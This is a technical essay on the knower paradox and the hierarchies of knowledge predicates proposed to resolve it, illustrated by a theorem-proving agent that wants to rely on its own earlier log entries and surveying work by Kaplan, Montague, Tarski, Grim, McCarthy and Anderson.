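# Hierarchies of knowledge predicates and an agent's trust in its own earlier reports

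## What a knowledge predicate is and what the agent needs from it

A knowledge predicate is a symbol, usually K, that a formal language applies to the names of its own sentences, so that K("p") reads "the agent knows p". Such predicates belong to epistemic logic, the logic of reasoning about knowledge. In 1960, David Kaplan and Richard Montague proved that a few plausible principles about K contradict one another once the language can talk about its own sentences. Philosophers call this the knower paradox. One repair, modeled on Alfred Tarski's 1933 treatment of truth, splits K into a series K₀, K₁, K₂ and so on, where any statement that one of these predicates is reliable must use a predicate higher in the series. If the index stands for a date, the series describes an agent that grows stronger over time and wants to rely on its earlier reports.

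Suppose an agent is a program that proves theorems and keeps a log. At stage 0 its axioms are those of Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the natural numbers with addition, multiplication and induction. Whenever it proves a sentence p, it adds the line "stage 0: I know p". Later its designers give it a stronger axiom, such as the principle Gerhard Gentzen used in 1936 to prove that PA is consistent. This principle extends induction beyond the natural numbers, up to an infinite ordinal called ε₀. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that PA cannot prove it. With Gentzen's principle among its axioms, the agent can add "stage 1: I know that PA is consistent", which it could not prove at stage 0.

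Suppose also that the log holds only the sentences, because the proofs took up too much space. At stage 1 the agent needs p again and finds the old line in the log. It is hard to say whether the agent may simply use p.

### Names for sentences

K has to be applied to a name, and the language of arithmetic has names only for numbers. Kurt Gödel solved this by numbering the sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* describes a standard scheme in which each symbol gets a number. For example, 0 gets 1, the successor mark ′ ("plus one") gets 2, and the equals sign gets 5. A string of symbols is then coded as a product of prime powers, with the first symbol's number as the exponent of 2, the second's as the exponent of 3, and so on. The sentence 0 = 0 has the symbol numbers 1, 5, 1, so its code is 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Decoding is also mechanical, because every number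 factorises into primes in only one way. The number 18 is 2¹ × 3², so it decodes to 0′, the numeral for one. Logicians write ⌜p⌝ for the code of p.

K(2430) is the formal version of "I know that 0 = 0". It is also a string of symbols, so it has its own code once K has a symbol number. Written in full, the numeral for 2430 is a zero followed by 2430 successor marks, so K(2430) has 2434 symbols and its code is a product of powers of the first 2434 primes. That number is impractical to compute by hand, but a program could do it. The agent can then apply K to the result to state that it knows that it knows that 0 = 0.

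A predicate like this takes a term and yields a sentence, whereas the modal operator used in much of epistemic logic attaches directly to a sentence, as "not" does. Davis and Morgenstern, in *Epistemic Logic and its Applications* (tutorial notes dated 1983, though they cite work from 1993), compare the predicate to direct quotation and the operator to indirect quotation. Direct quotation treats words as an object, whatever they mean, so a witness can testify that the child said "blick wug". The witness can't testify that the child said that blick wug, because indirect quotation needs a meaningful sentence. A knowledge predicate likewise treats sentences as objects.

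A knowledge predicate lets the agent generalise over sentences. "Every line from stage 0 is true" and "I know something now that I did not know then" each need a variable that ranges over sentences, and an ordinary modal operator cannot take one as its argument. One statement that Davis and Morgenstern find easy to express with a predicate is that a database keeps the exact text of all its transactions. Such a database is very nearly the agent's log. They also list the drawbacks: clumsy notation, no effective method for automating the reasoning, and paradox.

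*Languages with Self Reference II* argues that replacing the knowledge predicate with an operator does not in itself avoid the paradox, because modal logics run into the same inconsistencies when they have the same means of self-reference. The usual operator avoids them because it is less expressive. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011), which writes K directly in front of formulas, constructs a machine that knows arithmetic, draws logical consequences, knows only truths, and knows that it knows only truths. That combination fails when K is instead a predicate on the codes of formulas.

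### Sentences that speak of themselves

It fails because of the diagonal lemma. For any formula A(x) with one free variable, the lemma supplies a sentence D such that the theory proves

D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

D holds exactly if D has the property A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* gives the construction, which needs only one trick:

1. A formula with a gap, such as "x is even", has a code number, and nothing prevents anyone from putting that very number into the gap. Call this feeding the formula to itself.
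2. Given A(x), write a new formula B(x): "the sentence that results from feeding formula number x to itself has the property A". Substitution is a mechanical operation on codes, so arithmetic can express this.
3. B(x) has a code, say k. Feed B(x) to itself. The result is B(k); call it D.
4. D states that the sentence that results from feeding formula number k to itself has the property A. Formula number k is B(x), and feeding it to itself gives D. Arithmetic can verify this computation, and so it proves the equivalence.

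Most sentences of this sort are harmless. Let A(x) be "x is not among the codes in the stage 0 log". The log is finite, so A(x) is a list of inequalities such as x ≠ 2430. The lemma yields a sentence D equivalent to "D is not in the stage 0 log". D contains the numeral for every code in the log, so its own code is larger than any of them. D is therefore true, and PA proves it.

The lemma guarantees only that D and A(⌜D⌝) provably have the same truth value, not that they have the same meaning. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Gödel's theorems warns against relying on the common description of D as a sentence that "says of itself" that it has the property A. *Self-Reference and the Languages of Arithmetic* adds that a diagonal sentence refers to itself by description rather than by name, much as "the only sentence on the blackboard is short" does when it is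 the only sentence on the blackboard. What follows requires only the provable equivalence.

If A(x) is "the agent knows the negation of x", the result is the knower sentence, a D with D ↔ K(⌜¬D⌝), from which Kaplan and Montague derived their contradiction. Such sentences are hard to forbid, because a language with addition, multiplication and a predicate K already contains the knower sentence. *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes* (Gorbow, 2023) cites Saul Kripke's remark that Gödel made self-referential sentences "as incontestably legitimate as arithmetic itself".

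### What a designer wants from K

Kaplan and Montague's contradiction needs three principles, and the designer of the log has a reason to want every one of them.

Factivity is the principle that whatever the agent knows is true. It is written as the schema K(⌜p⌝) → p, with one axiom for each sentence p. Factivity makes the log worth reading, since a reader who accepts that the agent knew p can conclude p without considering the agent further. According to *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics* (2014), Égré defines a knowledge predicate as one that satisfies factivity. This alone is a weak condition, since a predicate that applies to no sentence satisfies it. It also can't be confirmed by inspecting the agent. As Davis and Morgenstern point out, judging whether the contents of a knowledge base are true also requires knowing what the symbols mean and how the world is. Their example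 is a man who firmly believes that the world is flat. He does not know that it is flat, and he also does not know that he fails to know it.

Knowledge of factivity means that the agent itself knows that whatever it knows is true, K(⌜K(⌜p⌝) → p⌝). Without it, the designer can still read "I know p" in the log and conclude p, but the agent reading the same line has no premise that lets it infer p from "I knew p". *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) treats factivity and knowledge of factivity as separate assumptions and notes that one can weaken the second without weakening the first.

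In many presentations, the assumption is implicit in a rule called necessitation, which allows the step from a proof of p to K(⌜p⌝). If factivity is an axiom, one application of the rule produces knowledge of factivity, as Gorbow notes of a version of the paradox that Montague published in 1963. The rule applies only to what the system has proved outright, so it does not yield p → K(⌜p⌝), which would make the agent omniscient.

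Closure extends the agent's knowledge to the consequences of what it knows. In Kaplan and Montague's form, if PA proves p → q and the agent knows p, then the agent knows q. The agent needs closure because no log can list everything. If it has recorded that some number is divisible by 4, it should count as knowing that the number is even without a separate entry.

Closure under logical consequence is plainly false of people. Davis and Morgenstern remark that anyone who knew the axioms of a mathematical field would know all its theorems, and that even in propositional logic, which analyses sentences only in terms of "and", "or" and "not", deciding what follows from what is co-NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. Gorbow concedes that the ordinary concept of knowledge hardly supports closure. He keeps it anyway, partly because a solution to the paradox ought to show that the principle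 is consistent, and partly because everything that follows from an agent's knowledge is a useful limiting case of what it knows. For a theorem prover the idealisation is fairly mild, since K can mean "could prove, given time", though the agent then knows far more than it has logged.

### Truth, and why it needs a second language

The idea of splitting K into levels comes from the theory of truth. Tarski held that a definition of "true" for a language is adequate only if it implies every instance of the schema

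True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A.

The English sentence "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white" is an instance of the truth schema for German. Factivity is the left-to-right half of this schema with K in place of True. The right-to-left half would be absurd for knowledge, since there are many truths that any given agent doesn't know.

Tarski's undefinability theorem states that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic has no formula Tr(x) that satisfies the schema Tr(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for every sentence φ of the theory. If there were such a formula, the diagonal lemma applied to ¬Tr(x) would give a sentence L with L ↔ ¬Tr(⌜L⌝). L is an arithmetical version of the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true". The schema gives Tr(⌜L⌝) ↔ L, so Tr(⌜L⌝) ↔ ¬Tr(⌜L⌝), which is a contradiction. Gödel had noticed the same obstacle in 1930, while working towards the incompleteness theorems.

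Tarski concluded that the language whose sentences are under discussion, the object language, must differ from the language in which one calls them true, the metalanguage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions*, the metalanguage contains a copy of the object language, can describe that language's sentences and syntax, and also has the predicate True. It must be essentially stronger than the object language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Semantic Theory of Truth* uses German as the object language and English as the metalanguage. The example is a little misleading, since English is no stronger than German, but it shows the two languages' separate roles. "True" in the metalanguage means "true in German", so it does not apply to English sentences that contain it.

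A single language can contain truth predicates that each cover only some of its sentences. Set theory cannot define truth for all its sentences, but Azriel Levy showed that it can define truth for each class in an increasing series, and every sentence of set theory is provably equivalent to a sentence in one of these classes. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to define knowledge predicates in the same way.

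Knowledge closely parallels truth here. *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics* describes the knower paradox as the arithmetic undefinability of knowledge. It also points out that Montague's 1963 theorem generalises Tarski's, because any truth predicate is factive and obeys necessitation. A knowledge predicate therefore leads to inconsistency under weaker assumptions than Tarski's theorem makes about truth.

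### What a theory can prove about its own proofs

Arithmetic can define provability but not truth. Proofs are sequences of formulas, so they have codes too, and a program can check whether x is the code of a proof in theory T of the sentence with code y. T proves the sentence when such an x exists, and logicians write this as Prov_T(y). A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger condition.

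T cannot assert its own soundness in one sentence, because it has no truth predicate to do it with. It can try to do so piecemeal, through the reflection principle, the schema

Prov_T(⌜A⌝) → A.

This is factivity with provability in place of knowledge. Two theorems limit how much of it T can prove. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The reflection principle for A = "0 = 1" amounts to the consistency of T, so a consistent T cannot prove every instance of the schema. Löb's theorem (1955) states that T proves the instance Prov_T(⌜A⌝) → A if and only if T proves A.

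Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture holds" only if it proves the conjecture itself. This is surprising, because one would expect PA to prove the conditional whether or not it can prove the conjecture.

The agent at stage 0 runs into this problem when it finds an old line, "I know p", with no proof attached. If "I know p" means "PA proves p", the agent needs the reflection instance "if PA proves p, then p" to conclude p. That instance is available only where PA proves p anyway, so the agent might as well look for the proof again.

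The agent has even more trouble proving lines that report ignorance. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so a proof that PA does not prove some q would also prove that PA is consistent. On the same reading of "know", a consistent stage 0 agent can therefore never prove a line of the form "I do not know q", even if the line is true.

All these limits concern what a theory proves about itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Gödel's theorems stresses that they leave open whether a theory's consistency can be established by other means. The stage 1 agent uses Gentzen's principle to prove that PA is consistent.

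### Was it made, was it knowledge, may the agent use it?

It is easy to run together three things one might ask about the line "stage 0: I know p".

The agent can look up whether it made the entry. If the file is intact, the log is a finite list of codes, and even a weak theory of arithmetic is enough to confirm that ⌜p⌝ is on it.

The entry may still not have been knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* describes a norm on which people should assert only what they know, and supports it with lotteries. In a draw with a million tickets, a given ticket will almost certainly lose, yet people hesitate to assert that it will until they have heard the result. Whoever asserts something presents themselves as knowing it, which is why "How do you know?" is a fair reply. An agent that writes a line in its log also presents itself as knowing it, and it can be wrong.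 If the designers had included a false axiom in stage 0, the log could contain lines that had valid proofs but were never knowledge, and nothing in the file would distinguish them from the rest.

Whether the agent may use p now depends on its present axioms. It must get from the line in its log to K(⌜p⌝), and from K(⌜p⌝) to p, and it needs a premise for each step. Without those premises, it can only prove p again, even if every line in the log was knowledge. If its premises are too strong, it will derive a false conclusion from a false line. The knower paradox is an obstacle to the most obvious premise, which is knowledge of factivity for a single K that covers all the agent's sentences.

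## Testing a single knowledge predicate for contradiction

Kaplan and Montague found their contradiction while working on a puzzle about a school exam. A teacher announces that there will be an exam next week and that the pupils won't know on the morning of the exam that it is that day. The pupils reason that it can't be on Friday, because by Friday morning they would know. With Friday excluded, it can't be on Thursday either, and so on back to Monday. They conclude that there will be no exam, and then the teacher surprises them with one on Wednesday. Jerzak (2017) explains in *Non-Classical Knowledge* that the knower paradox comes from reading the announcement as partly about itself: either there will be a surprise exam, or the pupils can't know this very announcement. Later writers dropped the exam, and De Vos, Verbrugge and Kooi (2023), in *Solutions to the Knower Paradox in the Light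 of Haack's Criteria*, put what remains into English as "We know that this statement is false".

### The argument of 1960

Let PA be Peano arithmetic with K added to its vocabulary but no axioms about K. PA proves D ↔ K(⌜¬D⌝), where D is the knower sentence. Let F be K(⌜¬D⌝) → ¬D, the instance of factivity for ¬D.

| Line | Sentence | Reason | Principles about K behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D ↔ K(⌜¬D⌝) | diagonal lemma | none |
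| 2 | K(⌜¬D⌝) → ¬D | this is F | factivity |
| 3 | D → ¬D | lines 1 and 2 | factivity |
| 4 | ¬D | line 3, since a sentence that implies its own negation is false | factivity |
| 5 | PA proves F → ¬D | lines 1 to 4, with F as an assumption | none |
| 6 | K(⌜F⌝) | the agent knows F | knowledge of factivity |
| 7 | K(⌜¬D⌝) | lines 5 and 6, by closure | knowledge of factivity, closure |
| 8 | D | lines 1 and 7 | knowledge of factivity, closure |
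| 9 | D and ¬D | lines 4 and 8 | all three |

Lines 1 to 4 derive ¬D from F using only the diagonal lemma and logic, so PA proves the conditional F → ¬D. Line 5 does not mean that PA proves ¬D itself. Closure in Kaplan and Montague's form covers such conditionals, so an agent that knows F also knows ¬D.

Lines 1 to 4 alone cause no contradiction. A designer who accepts F can prove ¬D and then conclude, by line 1, that the agent does not know ¬D. So ¬D is a truth that the designer can prove but the agent can't know. A contradiction arises when the agent is also given F and repeats the designer's reasoning.

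The argument needs only one instance of each principle, as the version in *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower* (Grim, 1988) makes clear. Withdrawing factivity from doubtful cases, such as unproved conjectures, therefore doesn't prevent the contradiction if F and the agent's knowledge of F stay. If the agent reasons from all three principles, it proves both D and ¬D. Classical logic then lets it prove any sentence, so its log will eventually contain "I know that 0 = 1".

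The table doesn't depend on K meaning knowledge, either. Grim's *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower* (1993) repeats the logician Richmond Thomason's list of other predicates for which the same principles look tempting, including "is certain", "can be demonstrated" and "follows from what I know". A designer who renames the predicate "verified" has the same problem.

### Premises hidden in the rules

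Montague's 1963 version looks shorter. It replaces both knowledge of factivity and closure with necessitation, the rule that theorems are known. Petzolt (2008), in *A Paradox Remains*, states the result as follows: a theory is inconsistent if it has Robinson arithmetic (a weak fragment of PA without induction), factivity and necessitation. Lines 1 to 4 prove ¬D as before. Since factivity is now an axiom, ¬D is a theorem, so necessitation yields K(⌜¬D⌝), and line 1 turns this into D.

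Halbach and Horsten (2021), in *Self-Referential Gettier Sentences*, doubt that necessitation holds for knowledge. The usual defence is that someone who has proved a sentence believes it with justification, and so knows it. This assumes that justified true belief is enough for knowledge, which Edmund Gettier disputed in 1963. For example, a person who reads the right time off a stopped clock has a justified belief that is true only by luck. Halbach and Horsten turn the paradox into a new counterexample. They take a sentence G that is equivalent to "the agent does not know G", such as the sentence ¬D above. G follows from factivity. An agent who has followed the proof has a justified true belief in G but does not know G, because G is true only if the agent does not know it. Anyone who accepts this counterexample can no longer rely on the usual defence of necessitation.

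This is a reasonable solution for people, but it is less useful for the log, where the agent writes "I know p" after every proof. If K(⌜p⌝) means only that the agent can prove p from its axioms, arithmetic can confirm each such proof, so the rule holds by construction. The agent must then give up factivity, because by Löb's theorem a consistent agent can prove K(⌜p⌝) → p only for sentences p it can already prove.

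Closure can also give the agent knowledge of factivity. Kaplan and Montague's closure covers only what follows by arithmetic. Suppose the designer extends it to whatever follows in the whole theory, with factivity among the axioms. Then ¬D is a theorem and follows from anything, including 0 = 0. An agent that knows 0 = 0 therefore knows ¬D, which leads to the contradiction again. Grim credits this observation to Robert Barnes. Deleting "the agent knows F" from the axioms thus does not prevent the contradiction if closure is this broad.

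### Belief without factivity

A cautious designer might stop claiming that the log is true and speak of belief instead. Thomason showed in *A Note on Syntactical Treatments of Modality* (1980) that this leads to a similar result. Write B for the agent's belief and suppose that

- the agent believes the theorems of arithmetic;
- if it believes p → q and believes p, it believes q;
- if it believes p, it believes that it believes p;
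- for each p, it believes the sentence B(⌜p⌝) → p.

Factivity is not assumed here, so some of the agent's beliefs may be false. The fourth condition is only that the agent trusts itself. Let D be a sentence equivalent to B(⌜¬D⌝). The agent believes this equivalence because arithmetic proves it, and it believes B(⌜¬D⌝) → ¬D by the fourth condition. These two beliefs imply ¬D, as in lines 1 to 4, so the agent believes ¬D. By the third condition, it believes that it believes ¬D, which is B(⌜¬D⌝). It also believes that B(⌜¬D⌝) is equivalent to D, so it believes D. Since D and ¬D together imply every sentence, the agent believes every sentence.

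The designer's theory is still consistent, because describing an agent that believes everything involves no contradiction, but the agent's log is useless. Dropping factivity does not help an agent that is still convinced of its own accuracy.

Even a very modest kind of accuracy causes trouble. Halbach and Horsten report an observation by Jan Heylen about justified belief, here written J. Consider the principle that if the agent justifiably believes that it does not justifiably believe p, then it does not:

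J(⌜¬J(⌜p⌝)⌝) → ¬J(⌜p⌝).

This principle is factivity restricted to reports of missing belief, and some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, have found it plausible. Together with necessitation and closure, it yields a contradiction. Let G be equivalent to ¬J(⌜G⌝), and suppose an agent justifiably believes G. It then also justifiably believes ¬J(⌜G⌝), because the two are provably equivalent, so by the principle it does not justifiably believe G. This contradicts the supposition, which proves ¬J(⌜G⌝) and therefore G. Necessitation then gives J(⌜G⌝), which contradicts ¬J(⌜G⌝). One would expect an agent that can get anything about itself right to get reports like "I do not believe p" right, but Halbach and Horsten suggest that the contradiction might be good evidence against the principle.

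### Whether closure is to blame

Few writers want to give up factivity for knowledge itself, and the debate has mostly been about which of the other principles in the table is false. Jerzak, who blames classical logic instead, describes how the debate developed. Stephen Maitzen argued in 1998 for abandoning closure. Cross (2001) replied in *The Paradox of the Knower without Epistemic Closure* with a version of the paradox that does not assume closure. Gabriel Uzquiano answered in 2004 with *The Paradox of the Knower without Epistemic Closure?*

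People plainly do not know everything that follows from what they know, but Grim thinks this does not settle the matter in Maitzen's favour. Human forgetfulness and lack of time are contingent limits, whereas the argument purports to show that even an ideal knower without these limits is logically impossible. The argument applies equally if K means "knowable in principle".

The argument also needs only a very weak form of closure. Some philosophers reject closure because risk accumulates over many premises. For example, an author can have good reason to believe each sentence in a book and still have good reason to expect a mistake somewhere in it. Jerzak observes that this kind of objection does not apply to line 7, which draws its conclusion from a single premise, F.

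If closure is built into the predicate, the argument no longer has to assume that the agent knows the consequences of what it knows. Let K\*(x) mean "x follows by arithmetic from something the agent knows", and let D be equivalent to K\*(⌜¬D⌝). Write F\* for K\*(⌜¬D⌝) → ¬D. As before, arithmetic proves F\* → ¬D. Now suppose that F\* is true and that the agent knows it. Then ¬D follows by arithmetic from F\*, which the agent knows, so K\*(⌜¬D⌝) holds and D is true. But F\* also gives ¬D, which is a contradiction.

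Poggiolesi (2008), in *Three Solutions to the Knower Paradox*, infers from Cross's result that closure cannot be the source of the original paradox. This does not follow, because two inconsistent sets of premises may each contain a different false premise. Closure could therefore still be false even though a contradiction can be derived without it. A paradox of this kind can show only that giving up closure is not enough to avoid contradiction.

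Even that depends on the new premises. F\* is hard to deny, at least for anyone who thinks that knowledge is factive and that deduction in arithmetic preserves truth. It is less clear that the agent knows F\*. The agent would naturally learn it by inferring it from those two facts, but counting the result of an inference as knowledge relies on closure again, if only in a particular case. A defender of Maitzen can therefore accept that the agent knows F and deny that it knows F\*. Jerzak reports that Uzquiano himself concludes that closure might be at fault after all.

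Poggiolesi takes better reasons for blaming knowledge of factivity from C. Anthony Anderson's 1983 paper. One is an analogy with proof. If K means "PA proves", closure holds, and factivity holds because PA proves only truths. Knowledge of factivity would mean that PA proves each instance of its own soundness, which contradicts Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Another reason is that factivity and closure are general conditions on knowledge, while knowledge of factivity is the assumption that the agent knows something in particular. Anderson said that these reasons were not conclusive.

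How far the analogy holds depends on what kind of knowledge K stands for. In *The Paradox of the Knower revisited*, Dean and Kurokawa (2014) distinguish a "thin" notion, which does not involve evidence or justification, from a "thick" one that resembles mathematical provability, and they argue that the paradox concerns the thick one. The agent with the log has thick knowledge, because it knows p when it can prove p. Closure is a very safe principle for such an agent, because it can get from proofs of p and p → q to a proof of q in one more step. Its designer would do better to restrict what the agent knows about its own factivity than to restrict closure.

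### Making knowledge an operator

Another option is to replace K with a modal operator □, so that □p reads "the agent knows p". The argument in the table then stops at line 1, because the diagonal lemma needs a formula A(x) in which x stands for a number, and □x is then ungrammatical, just as "not seven" is not a sentence. We also can't write D out directly as □¬D, because D would have to contain itself as a proper part.

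The operator versions of all three principles are consistent with arithmetic. Grim mentions a proof by Evan Conyers that deletes every □ from a derivation. The factivity axiom, □p → p, and knowledge of factivity, □(□p → p), both become p → p. Closure allows the step from a proof of p → q to □p → □q, which becomes a step from p → q to itself. Every line of the derivation is now a theorem of ordinary arithmetic, so a derivation of a contradiction would show that arithmetic was already inconsistent. This method fails for a predicate because deleting K from K(2430) leaves the number 2430, which is not a sentence.

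Treating knowledge as an operator avoids the contradiction only because the self-referential sentence is missing. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* derives the contradiction without arithmetic by taking an ordinary propositional letter and assuming as an axiom the equivalence that the diagonal lemma would have supplied.

In his 1993 paper, Grim constructs such a sentence using an operator. He uses sentences as names, where Gödel used numbers. He lists all the formulas of the language and all its sentences, and lets the nth sentence stand for the nth formula. If 0 = 0 is the first sentence, it stands for the first formula, whatever that formula is about. Here A° denotes the sentence that stands for A. Because A° is a sentence, an operator Δ can grammatically attach to it, and Grim reads Δ(A°) as "the formula that A° stands for is known".

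He then adds quantifiers over sentences and a symbol for the operation, on these stand-ins, of applying a formula to itself. He uses these to prove a diagonal lemma for operators, which yields a sentence S equivalent to ¬Δ(S°). If Δ obeys factivity and closure, and Δ(T°) holds for some simple tautology T, the contradiction follows as before. The added quantifiers and symbol do not cause the contradiction, since Grim shows that the system containing them is consistent if Robinson arithmetic is.

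Δ takes a sentence and yields a sentence, which is supposed to define an operator. Grim partly agrees with the objection that Δ is really a predicate, and he points out that an ordinary operator, applied to A itself and not to A°, remains consistent even in his enriched system. But if Δ counts as a predicate despite its form, grammar can't be what protects operators from contradiction. The difference lies in how much of its own language a system can talk about.

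A shorter construction in Grim's 1988 paper bears more directly on the log. Suppose the agent's language has an operator □, quantifiers over sentences, and a relation N(x, p) that holds when x is the code of p. Then the designer can define

K(x): there is a p such that N(x, p) and □p.

This K applies to codes, and all three principles seem as plausible for it as for □, so the argument in the table leads to a contradiction for K too. An agent that keeps its log as text needs something like N to get from the string on file to the sentence it encodes. It also needs quantifiers to say that every line from stage 0 is true. An agent that does neither can safely use an operator, but it can make little use of its log.

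The same construction works against the objection that knowledge applies to propositions and not to sentences. Replacing N(x, p) with "sentence x expresses proposition p" again makes the defined K a predicate of sentences.

### Checking a set of axioms

No mechanical test can decide in general whether a theory is consistent. But a designer can use the derivations above to look for the known contradictions and to confirm that a theory has none.

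1. See whether the language can build the knower sentence D. It can if K applies to codes and the theory includes Robinson arithmetic, and it can if an operator comes with quantifiers over sentences and a naming relation. If K is an ordinary operator without such additions, try Conyers's erasure. If every axiom turns into a theorem of arithmetic, the theory is consistent, provided arithmetic is.
2. See whether the theory contains F, the instance of factivity for ¬D. If so, it proves ¬D.
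3. If it does, look for any route to K(⌜¬D⌝). Necessitation is one. Knowledge of F with closure under arithmetic is another, and so is knowledge of a single tautology with closure under the whole theory. Any of these makes the theory inconsistent.
4. If the theory lacks F, see whether the agent believes in its own accuracy and satisfies Thomason's other conditions. If so, it believes everything. Look also for axioms that make its reports of missing belief accurate, since with necessitation and closure these are contradictory.
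5. If nothing has turned up, find a meaning for K under which all the axioms are true. Until then the theory has only survived some attempts to refute it.

Suppose a designer who has read about the paradox leaves out knowledge of factivity. The theory has the axioms of PA, factivity for every sentence, and K(⌜0 = 0⌝). It also has generous closure, meaning that whenever the theory itself proves p → q, it has K(⌜p⌝) → K(⌜q⌝). It has no necessitation rule and no axiom stating that the agent knows anything about its own reliability. The theory still fails at step 3. Factivity proves ¬D, so the theory also proves 0 = 0 → ¬D. Closure then gives K(⌜0 = 0⌝) → K(⌜¬D⌝). Since the agent knows that 0 = 0, it knows ¬D, which is equivalent to D and so contradicts the earlier proof of ¬D.

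Now let K(x) abbreviate "PA proves x", as for the agent at stage 0. The axioms are those of PA, factivity for every sentence of arithmetic, closure under PA only, and K(⌜p⌝) → K(⌜K(⌜p⌝)⌝), which says that the agent knows what it knows. Modus ponens is the only rule, apart from the ordinary rules for quantifiers. This theory contains F and proves ¬D, but it can't then derive K(⌜¬D⌝), because it lacks necessitation and its closure axiom covers only what PA proves, which does not include ¬D. The theory also passes step 5, because PA proves only truths, so all these axioms are true of the natural numbers and therefore consistent. Poggiolesi favours the modal counterpart of this theory, GL\*, as a description of an idealised mathematician. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that the theorems of GL\* are exactly the modal formulas that are true of the numbers whichever arithmetical sentences replace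 their letters.

With K read this way, ¬D is equivalent to "PA does not prove ¬D". Gödel used this sentence for his first incompleteness theorem, and PA proves it equivalent to the consistency of PA. The agent at stage 0 can't know ¬D, but the agent at stage 1, which has Gentzen's principle, can prove it and enter it in the log.

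## Building the levels and proving them consistent

The agent at stage 1 can prove a sentence that the agent at stage 0 can't know, which suggests giving them different predicates, K₀ and K₁. There are two ways to design such a series, and writers often call both Tarskian. In the strict design, Kₙ is factive only for sentences from levels below n. In the other, Kₙ is factive for every sentence in the language, including sentences about higher levels, but the agent does not know this until level n + 1.

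Several philosophers and computer scientists worked on such repairs between 1978 and 1986. Grim (1993) credits Brian Skyrms, Tyler Burge, C. Anthony Anderson, and J. des Rivières and Hector Levesque with showing that predicates do not always lead to the paradox.

### Restricting what each predicate covers

The strict design treats knowledge as Tarski treated truth, so no predicate covers sentences that contain it. Its axioms are:

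- Kₙ(⌜p⌝) → p, for each sentence p whose knowledge predicates all have indices below n;
- Kₙ₊₁(⌜Kₙ(⌜p⌝) → p⌝), for the same sentences p;
- Kₙ(⌜p⌝) → Kₙ(⌜q⌝), whenever PA proves p → q and both sentences have only indices below n.

K₀ covers pure arithmetic, K₁ covers arithmetic and sentences about K₀, and so on. In the version Grim describes, the grammar enforces this limit, so "The agent knows at level n that its level n knowledge is true" is not a sentence and nobody can assume it.

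When sentences have code numbers, grammar can't restrict which sentences a knowledge predicate applies to. K₀(2430) is well formed whichever sentence has the code 2430, and the diagonal lemma still gives a sentence Dₙ that is provably equivalent to Kₙ(⌜¬Dₙ⌝). The restriction therefore has to be in the axioms. Since Dₙ contains Kₙ, the first axiom does not cover ¬Dₙ, so the derivation of the paradox lacks the factivity premise it needs.

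These axioms leave open whether Dₙ is true. A designer can settle this by adding an axiom that Kₙ holds only of codes of sentences from lower levels. Then Kₙ(⌜¬Dₙ⌝) is false and ¬Dₙ is true. The agent doesn't know ¬Dₙ at level n, but only because the added axiom excludes it.

The strict design is easy to prove consistent. Let K₀ hold of exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, let K₁ hold of exactly the true sentences about arithmetic and K₀, and continue upwards. These definitions are not circular, because the range of each predicate depends only on the predicates below it. All three axioms and the extra axiom about range are true on this reading. An agent of this kind is omniscient about every level below its own, so the strict design limits which sentences the agent can know at a level but allows it to know every true sentence within that limit.

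Skyrms enforced the limit with names. As de Vos and colleagues present his system, it has a single predicate, Prov, which applies only to a sentence written out in quotation marks. If φ belongs to the language Lₙ, then Prov('φ') belongs to Lₙ₊₁. The theory for Lₙ₊₁ contains Prov('φ') → φ for each φ in Lₙ, and Prov('φ') for each theorem φ of the theory below. Factivity is therefore a theorem at one level, and Prov applies to it at the next. Paul Égré proved that the union of these theories is consistent if Robinson arithmetic is.

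De Vos and colleagues show that the theory has no knower sentence. If it proved some equivalence D ↔ Prov('¬D'), the usual derivation would make it inconsistent, but it is consistent. A similar argument excludes a Gödel sentence G with G ↔ ¬Prov('G'). Because that sentence is harmless, they judge the system too broad as a solution. The system also suits the log badly, because no formula can apply Prov to a code that a computation has returned. The agent therefore can't look up line 40 and assert that it knows whatever is there.

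### Restricting where the agent knows it is reliable

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, proposed the other design in *axiomatizing knowledge using consistency* (1981), a short note dated 21 October. He made knowledge a relation between a number and a sentence. With his number written as an index, the axioms are:

- Kₙ(⌜p⌝) → p;
- Kₙ₊₁(⌜Kₙ(⌜p⌝) → p⌝);
- Kₙ(⌜p⌝) → Kₙ(⌜q⌝), whenever q is derivable from p.

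McCarthy's axioms look like the strict axioms, but he puts no restriction on p and q, so K₀ is factive even for a sentence about K₇. He described the proposal as similar to Kaplan and Montague's suggestion of using levels of metalanguage, but easier to implement. "I'll bet the above axioms are consistent", he wrote, "but I don't know the technique for proving it."

*Formalisms for Reasoning About Knowledge* (1981), a draft from the same files dated a month later, drops the levels. It uses an operator, with S\*p meaning "S knows p", and a fictitious person called "any fool" who knows only what everybody knows. Any fool knows that whatever anyone knows is true, including what any fool knows. Conyers's erasure shows that this operator system is consistent without levels.

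Anderson's 1983 paper develops the indexed design in full. In Poggiolesi's presentation, his theory T₀ adds factivity and closure for K₀ to Robinson arithmetic. Each Tₙ₊₁ then adds factivity and closure for Kₙ₊₁, together with

Kₙ₊₁(⌜Kₙ(⌜α⌝) → α⌝),

where α is any sentence of the full language, whatever its indices. Level 0 has no axiom of this last kind, so an agent at level 0 need not know anything about its own reliability.

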